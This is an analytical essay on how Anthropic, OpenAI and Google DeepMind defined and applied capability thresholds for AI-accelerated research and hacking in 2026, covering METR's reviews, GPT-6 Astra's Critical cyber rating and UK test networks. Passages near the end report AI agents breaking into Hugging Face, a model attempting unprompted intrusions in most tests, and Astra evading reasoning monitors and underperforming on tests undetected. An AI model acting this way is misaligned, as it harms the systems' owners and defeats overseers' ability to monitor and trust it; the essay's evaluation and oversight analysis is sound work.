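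In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress was still short of its threshold for AI research. In November it declared that it had met the threshold. By then it had reworded the threshold more than once and run out of useful tests for it.

### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". This term covers both growth in the computing power that goes into a model and improvements in method that achieve more with the same computing power.

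| Version | Threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can automate entry-level AI research or dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Starting point |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Automating entry-level research becomes a lower level, and dramatic acceleration a higher one | Clearer |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Replaces the two levels |
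| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Clearer, and harder to meet than on the other reading |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic will "observe or expect" doubled progress | Much looser than 2.1 on replacing researchers |

Under the 2025 policy, if a model could do entry-level research, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. For the second level, dramatic acceleration, Anthropic also expected to need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves.

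A model no longer meets the threshold by being able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and this is the largest loosening in the table. A model could do a junior researcher's job long before it could replace everyone at Anthropic. The timing is also awkward. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before publishing the rewritten policy, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

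Less may have changed in practice than this suggests. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report the same day it ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic was therefore already doing something close to what crossing the lower level would have required, though it did so voluntarily and could more easily stop.

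The word "expect" did not make the threshold stricter or looser, because the 2025 definition of dramatic acceleration already covered an increase that Anthropic merely projected. The newer text does add two conditions, according to Zinner. It must be plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the same trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

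### What a doubling means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace squares the yearly growth factor. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 35 × 35, or about 1,200. To meet the threshold, the industry's best model would have had to improve by roughly that factor in a single year, not by a factor of 70.

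Doubling researchers' productivity would have a much smaller effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it as well as on the methods researchers develop. Suppose better methods and more computing power each contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To raise the total to 4 without faster growth in computing power, methods must contribute 3 units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

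Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace at which methods improve depends on the square root of each. With no extra computing power, tripling that pace takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this model to several speed-ups, assuming that methods and computing power originally contributed equally to progress.

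| How much faster researchers work | How much faster methods improve | How much faster capabilities improve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

These figures are rough. Allowing for uncertainty about the other steps, Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much labour is needed at first. The need then grows because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times. A tenfold speed-up also achieves more than having ten times as many staff, because people in a larger team get in one another's way. With the speed-up, each researcher does ten days' work in a day.

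The wording of version 3.0 could have meant either kind of doubling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified on April 2 that the doubling referred to capabilities, which the company said did not significantly change the substance. Under the other reading, Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold met that spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a reported fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but describes a true fourfold speed-up as very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

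The clarification was convenient for Anthropic but probably also correct. "Effective scaling" had always measured models rather than the people who build them. Productivity would also have been a poor trigger, because nobody can measure it well and, in Cotra's model, doubling it speeds up progress by only about a fifth.

### How the evidence changed as models passed the tests

In 2024 Anthropic tested whether models could do tasks that take an expert between two and eight hours. By February 2026 models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to rule out that the threshold had been reached.

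METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to give this same answer as those who thought it was 49 per cent, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey would not have shown that the chance was low.

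Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question again, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and they gave it no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

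Following up only on the alarming answers biases the count, even if every conversation is fair. Suppose one in five respondents misunderstood the question, whichever way they answered. Of the five who gave a high answer, one would change to a low one. Of the 11 who gave a low answer, about two would change to a high one, but nobody asks them. The count of high answers falls from five to four, when a full check would have raised it to about six.

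METR also objected to how the survey was framed. Its title mentioned ASL-4, its introduction told staff that their answers would help to rule the level in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers had also made it doubt that people can judge the effect on their own work. More fundamentally, METR thought Anthropic was ruling out the wrong thing, because progress could accelerate dramatically without full automation if models ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction of research.

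METR concluded that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's standard of evidence had weakened, although its conclusion was probably still right.

A survey of staff is also a poor safeguard against familiarity, because the respondents are the people who use the models most. If they had come to see capable AI assistants as ordinary, their sense of what could replace a colleague might have shifted too. But almost a third of them at first gave an answer that pointed towards the threshold, which is weak evidence that exposure had not made them complacent. The survey produced a clean result only after the follow-up.

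The tests were still inadequate as of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which discussed a model that Anthropic called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

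Anthropic responded to the loss of its tests by looking for other evidence, and increasingly examined how fast its models were improving as a group. It could instead have assumed that the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with biological weapons in May 2025. Tracking the rate of improvement does not require a test that the best model fails, but it can detect acceleration only after several models have shown it, when the research behind them is already finished.

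### A difference of 0.03

The August report covered models up to July 15, 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators suggested acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

METR read the private version too, and published its findings on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than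 "less than two". Anthropic had written in the private text that its overall acceleration plausibly exceeded a factor of 2, though it thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

The public statement was accurate but left out what readers most needed to know, which was how close the estimate was to the threshold. An acceleration of 1.2 is also less than a factor of 2, but it would have had very different implications. The estimate of 1.97 was only 1.5 per cent below 2, a tiny gap compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July, so the company was not denying a consensus among those who had seen the data.

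Fifteen months earlier, Anthropic had decided that Opus 4's 2.53 in the biological weapons trial was too close to the limit of 2.8. A result of 1.97 is much closer to a limit of 2, so under the old burden of proof Anthropic could hardly have ruled the threshold out in August. The limit stayed at 2, but a result just below it no longer kept Anthropic from ruling the threshold out.

### METR's estimate of the pace

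Alongside its review, METR released the results of a much larger investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

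Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate was around 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

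| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent improvement look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased models strengthens the case for acceleration. With only public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once when Mythos came out and then continued at the old rate. Anthropic's own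 estimates, in the documents it publishes with new models, had recently been at least 1.5 and then about 1.7.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, while other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Staff at Anthropic disagreed about AI's share. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. That is roughly the speed-up needed to double progress in Cotra's model, but people have a poor record of judging such speed-ups, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

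Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

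The explanation is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would increase the risk that the threshold is meant to address. But the best evidence about whether a company has crossed this threshold is also the information its competitors would most like to have, a problem that the biological weapons threshold shares only in part. A company will therefore nearly always have a good reason to withhold that evidence, even if it also has bad reasons for doing so.

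### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

The day after METR's publication, Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the redacted evidence. Cotra's argument was that METR's findings matched the policy's two criteria. METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast.

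According to Zinner, Anthropic compares its current pace of progress both with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without significant help from AI and with the progress it would now expect without such help. These comparisons can give different answers, which makes the policy less clear than it first appears.

METR's own figures illustrate this. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the increase is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the other 20 per cent is 0.18, so progress without AI would now run at about 1.18 times the earlier rate. Compared with that, the actual pace is

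1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

Anthropic could therefore have nearly doubled its past rate of progress and still be well short of double the rate it would have achieved without AI. With the same 80 per cent share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to meet the stricter comparison. That figure is towards the top of the range METR considers possible.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on which past period it uses as a baseline. AI was already helping with some research in 2024 and 2025, which could make the baseline too fast and the estimate too low. But METR warns that the same period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the estimate too high. A reasonable outsider could conclude from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or was just about to, but it would be much harder to conclude that the company was far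 from it.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic announced its change of view in the documents for its share sale. The model in the table, Claude Mythos 5.2, was its newest release. A system card is the technical document a developer publishes with a model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original prospectus | No current model exceeds the threshold, and the company may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
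| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

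The last two positions are compatible, though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, which does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The amendment is about how fast the company's models are improving, including models it has not built yet. Anthropic explicitly based its determination on what it expected rather than what it had observed from current models.

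There is a good argument for acting on expectations because, as the filing acknowledges, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. A rise in benchmark scores reflects how productive research was some months earlier. If the pace is doubling, a company that waits for a full year of results will spend that year working at the speed the threshold was meant to warn about. Anthropic's admission in the November 2 amendment that it had already missed one acceleration strengthens the argument.

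Outsiders cannot evaluate Anthropic's forecast because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages. Someone who followed Anthropic's safety publications but not its financial filings would have missed the most important finding it had made under its policy.

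Commercial incentives are harder to interpret here than with biological weapons. Investors are unlikely to welcome news that a product can help create a pandemic, but they might be pleased to learn that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors can sue over omissions. Declaring the threshold met may therefore have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. METR's findings, published five days earlier, had also made it awkward to keep saying that no current model exceeded the threshold.

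### What Anthropic did next

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more. Zinner sets out the plans that Anthropic's policy contains for this situation. The company intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of whether its models have acquired unwanted goals, and better internal searches for jailbreaks.

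These measures are useful, but none is as simple as holding a model back until its safeguards work. Most describe work that Anthropic should be doing anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell when the company has completed them.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the company's model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects that included alignment. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026),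 the company also set a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones.

The delay seems to have been a decision by Anthropic's leaders that the threshold may have influenced but did not compel. It came three weeks after the declaration and addressed the danger the threshold covers, but Amodei gave a more general reason for it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes his explanation that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and not to respond to a specific incident or concern. In April, Anthropic had also added a line to its policy to clarify that it may pause development even when the policy does not require this.

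The six-week delay was still a real sacrifice. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and eleven days later it told its new shareholders that its next major model would be late. The delay was also longer than the two-week pause that OpenAI had announced in August. In the same essay, Amodei called for rules that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A government rule like that would be stricter than the policy under which Anthropic had just met its own threshold.

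### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This measures productivity, which Anthropic has said its own threshold does not measure. Models should reach the High level much sooner than they double the overall rate of progress, but deciding whether they have reached it depends on the kind of judgement that METR found unreliable in Anthropic's survey.

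OpenAI's Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. It requires either an AI that is a better research scientist than any human or several months of progress in which each new generation of models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI calls the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one. A company that waited for the lagging indicator would already have spent months advancing at five times the 2024 pace.

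Google DeepMind's threshold has become less precise. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of the acceleration that would count. The September version referred only to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, and a separate, higher level covered a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost. Whatever the company's reason, removing the number made it easier to dispute whether a model had reached the threshold. The September wording also applied only to acceleration that had already happened, so Google DeepMind could not have used it to act on a forecast, as Anthropic did with its own threshold in November.

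### Whether Anthropic's threshold drifted

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic's threshold eroded. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached that level. Before the rewrite, it had relied for a rule-out on a survey that could not distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one. In August it reported a result of about 1.97 as less than 2, although it had once treated a much larger gap as too small. The requirements for dramatic acceleration also became weaker, since the 2025 policy would have required at least ASL-4 security and the 2026 policy mostly sets out plans.

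The November declaration is the best evidence against erosion. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it had observed the doubling, although it had several respectable arguments for not doing so. It could have cited the figure of 1.4 for all developers, or insisted on a comparison with progress without AI's help, which gives about 1.6 on METR's figures. It could also have pointed out that no existing model met the threshold and waited for another year of data. A company determined to stay below the threshold would have used at least one of these arguments.

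These two accounts are largely compatible, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when little follows automatically. Under the 2025 policy, the same declaration would have committed Anthropic to a standard of security that Anthropic itself says no leading developer can yet meet. The threshold may have stayed sensitive partly because Anthropic had already reduced what crossing it would trigger. An evaluator who checked only whether companies admit to crossing their thresholds would count the November declaration as a success and miss that its consequences had been reduced.

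Familiarity explains little of this. Anthropic's staff work with AI research assistants all day and thought the best one made them 12 times as fast, so they had not stopped noticing the ability. The company became more willing to acknowledge the acceleration as it became part of their routine. Familiarity might help to explain only the loss of the entry-level threshold, because helping with junior research was by then an everyday use of Claude. But the dates fit a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic had just complained that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached that level. This gave it a practical reason to want a different threshold, whether or not the ability still impressed anyone.

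Whether Mythos 5.2 could do an entry-level researcher's job remains unanswered. METR found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. Junior researchers do not usually make such contributions either. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required the company to find out whether the model could do the job, but the current threshold does not.

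## Thresholds for hacking

Hacking is the only field in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical, the top level of its danger scale. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later. Under its framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development at that level until it had decided what safeguards such a model needed. Astra is therefore the best test so far of whether the consequence attached to a top-level threshold still applies once a model reaches it.

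Hacking ability is also unusually hard to restrict, because defenders need it too. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser can repair it or use it to break in. A company that withholds a good hacking model also withholds it from the people who protect hospitals and banks, so it has a legitimate security reason to release the model in addition to its commercial reason.

### How OpenAI defines the two levels

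An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw in software, and a zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The table shows how OpenAI defined its two upper levels in December 2023 and redefined them in April 2025.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Without human help, the model can develop high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carry out such an operation when given a detailed strategy | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Mostly stricter, but vaguer |
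| Critical | The model can develop zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The same, except that the exploits need only work in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |

The change to the Critical level was an improvement. Nobody could show that a model had hacked all software, so OpenAI could have disputed that part of the old definition as long as one program remained unhacked. The High level is more debatable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it sounds vague and that models might greatly help human hackers before they automate anything. The 2023 framework had covered this kind of help at its Medium level, for example when a model more than doubled the speed of key hacking tasks. OpenAI removed that level in 2025, but it had always allowed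 itself to release Medium models, so the removal changed little in practice.

OpenAI quoted the 2025 definition of Critical without changes in August and September 2026, when it assessed Astra.

### What a Critical rating required

In 2023 OpenAI planned to score each model twice, before and after adding safeguards. It could continue developing a model only if the second score was High or lower, and release it only if that score was Medium or lower. For a model that was Critical before safeguards, it also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin a Critical-level task unless someone told it to.

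The 2025 framework replaced the second score with a judgement. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Safeguards against misuse of a High model must work before release. For a Critical model, safeguards must also work during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

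In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written that standard. It expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but seems not to have done so. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, but two weeks later it was still relying on the 2025 text. OpenAI therefore decided what a Critical model required when it already had one and wanted to release it. Companies write if-then commitments in advance largely to avoid this situation.

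### Four weeks in August

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. Six months later, its staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, August 7. The 2023 framework had included a worked example in which the company had six months' warning of a Critical rating in cybersecurity, but it released Astra four weeks after the first alarm.

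During those weeks, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. It encrypted the model's weights, isolated the systems it ran on, and monitored all of Astra's use of software tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company also delayed until August 28 its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

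These were real sacrifices, but the threshold was responsible for only some of them. In its September account, OpenAI links its two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI would probably have paused that training even without a Critical threshold.

The promise to halt development was never clearly tested, because OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. In August it treated the Critical level as possible and continued smaller-scale training while still working out its new requirements. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

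This may have been good planning, since under the framework the company should start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But a company could get the same result by delaying its formal finding until it was ready to launch. Anthropic left itself less room for such a delay in May 2025, when it applied the full ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

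### Whether Astra really was Critical

The evidence left OpenAI some room to rate Astra only High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no advice. After 29 hours, the model broke into a copy of a widely used browser, but the experts later found that the copy lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems.

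Outside testing also gave mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that Astra improved most over Sol on the easy challenges, solving 63 per cent compared with Sol's 14 per cent. On the hard ones, Astra solved 39 per cent and Sol 17 per cent, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

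OpenAI applied the wording of its threshold strictly, when a company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have cited Irregular's findings and waited for more evidence. It also handled saturation well. It retired two tests for the High level because models had saturated them, but it already treated its models as High and had harder tests ready for the next level.

The rating may have hurt OpenAI less than its name suggests, though. It did not prevent a launch, and security teams, who are potential customers, can take it as a sign that the model is very good at finding flaws. On November 5 the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra built for security work, and rated it Critical too. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux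 flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers it had already approved.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave defenders access to more of Astra's hacking ability than it gave ordinary users. The model was reaching ordinary ChatGPT users by September 8, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). In tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to create a demonstration exploit. With the settings for Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders whose identity OpenAI has checked, Astra completed 92 per cent.

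Astra might also have satisfied the stricter-sounding rule of 2023. A model that refuses nearly all such requests could plausibly score Medium after safeguards, and the 2023 framework mentioned restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. But the 2023 rule specified a level that the protected model had to reach. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI's leaders relied on an internal report to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, and only a summary of that report is public.

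There is some good evidence that the safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker using the released product must also get past separate filters and account checks. Four outside firms tested the combined system and found no jailbreak that OpenAI counted as serious. OpenAI itself found some that produced help with exploits, and says it has since dealt with them.

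The evidence about what Astra might do on its own initiative is less reassuring. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This evidence is somewhat less dependable than the 2023 framework had called for.

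The Critical threshold therefore still had some effect. It contributed to weeks of delay, expensive monitoring and a restricted public product. OpenAI also justified the release by its safeguards, not by the clause that lets it relax them after a rival's release. But OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra while it settled the Critical standard, and outsiders had no written version of that standard to check its decision against.

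### An intrusion before any model was Critical

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, the top threshold in its framework. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. The incident shows that a model can do harm well before it reaches the level at which its developer promises to halt. It does not show that OpenAI had set the threshold too high, because the damage was far below the severe harm that the framework is meant to prevent.

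OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. It gave models very difficult tasks and a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted a break-in in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. Astra would rank as the more dangerous model under a capability threshold, which is correct if the worry is a criminal who gets past the safeguards, but Sol was the more dangerous one in this test of unprompted break-ins.

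The incident changed OpenAI's practices more than its framework. The company isolated its research systems more strictly, required monitoring in more of its training and demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour before large runs. It also wrote that it needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework, but it kept the same threshold for hacking.

### What the UK's test networks show

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures the hacking ability of leading models independently of the companies' thresholds. It builds simulated company networks and counts how often a model takes one over without human help.

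In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on a network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* gives the institute's estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also completed a second network, Cooling Tower. The institute published the results on Zero Energy, its hardest network, on December 1.

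| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
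| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The institute put the median cost of a takeover by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

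With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 takeovers between April and May could easily be luck. Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do that only about one time in twenty.

The networks also became harder to hack. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, whereas Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

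Real attacks would be harder in some ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The institute still thinks the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Given this later evidence, OpenAI's September decision to rate Astra as Critical, despite Irregular's mixed findings, looks better justified.

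### Google DeepMind's cyber level

Google DeepMind's thresholds for hacking have become fewer and less specific. Its first framework, in May 2024, had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations and another for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks. In February 2025 the company redefined the second level as help that cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. In September 2025 it kept a single level, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm "at severe scale". This revision removed the tenfold figure, which outsiders could have used to challenge the company's findings, and also removed such a figure from the thresholds for AI research.

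The company reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the early-warning alert for this kind of help, and that a model might reach the threshold within months. That November, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also set off the alert but had not reached the threshold. A factor of ten is hard to measure, so the company could have dropped it as an honest correction. But the timing was unfortunate, because its models had already begun to set off the alert.

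### A model that Anthropic withheld without a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for hacking. In October 2024 the policy listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate, and mentioned limited access as one possible response. No hacking threshold could therefore have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back anyway because it considered it too powerful for general release. Anthropic announced a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing at the same time.

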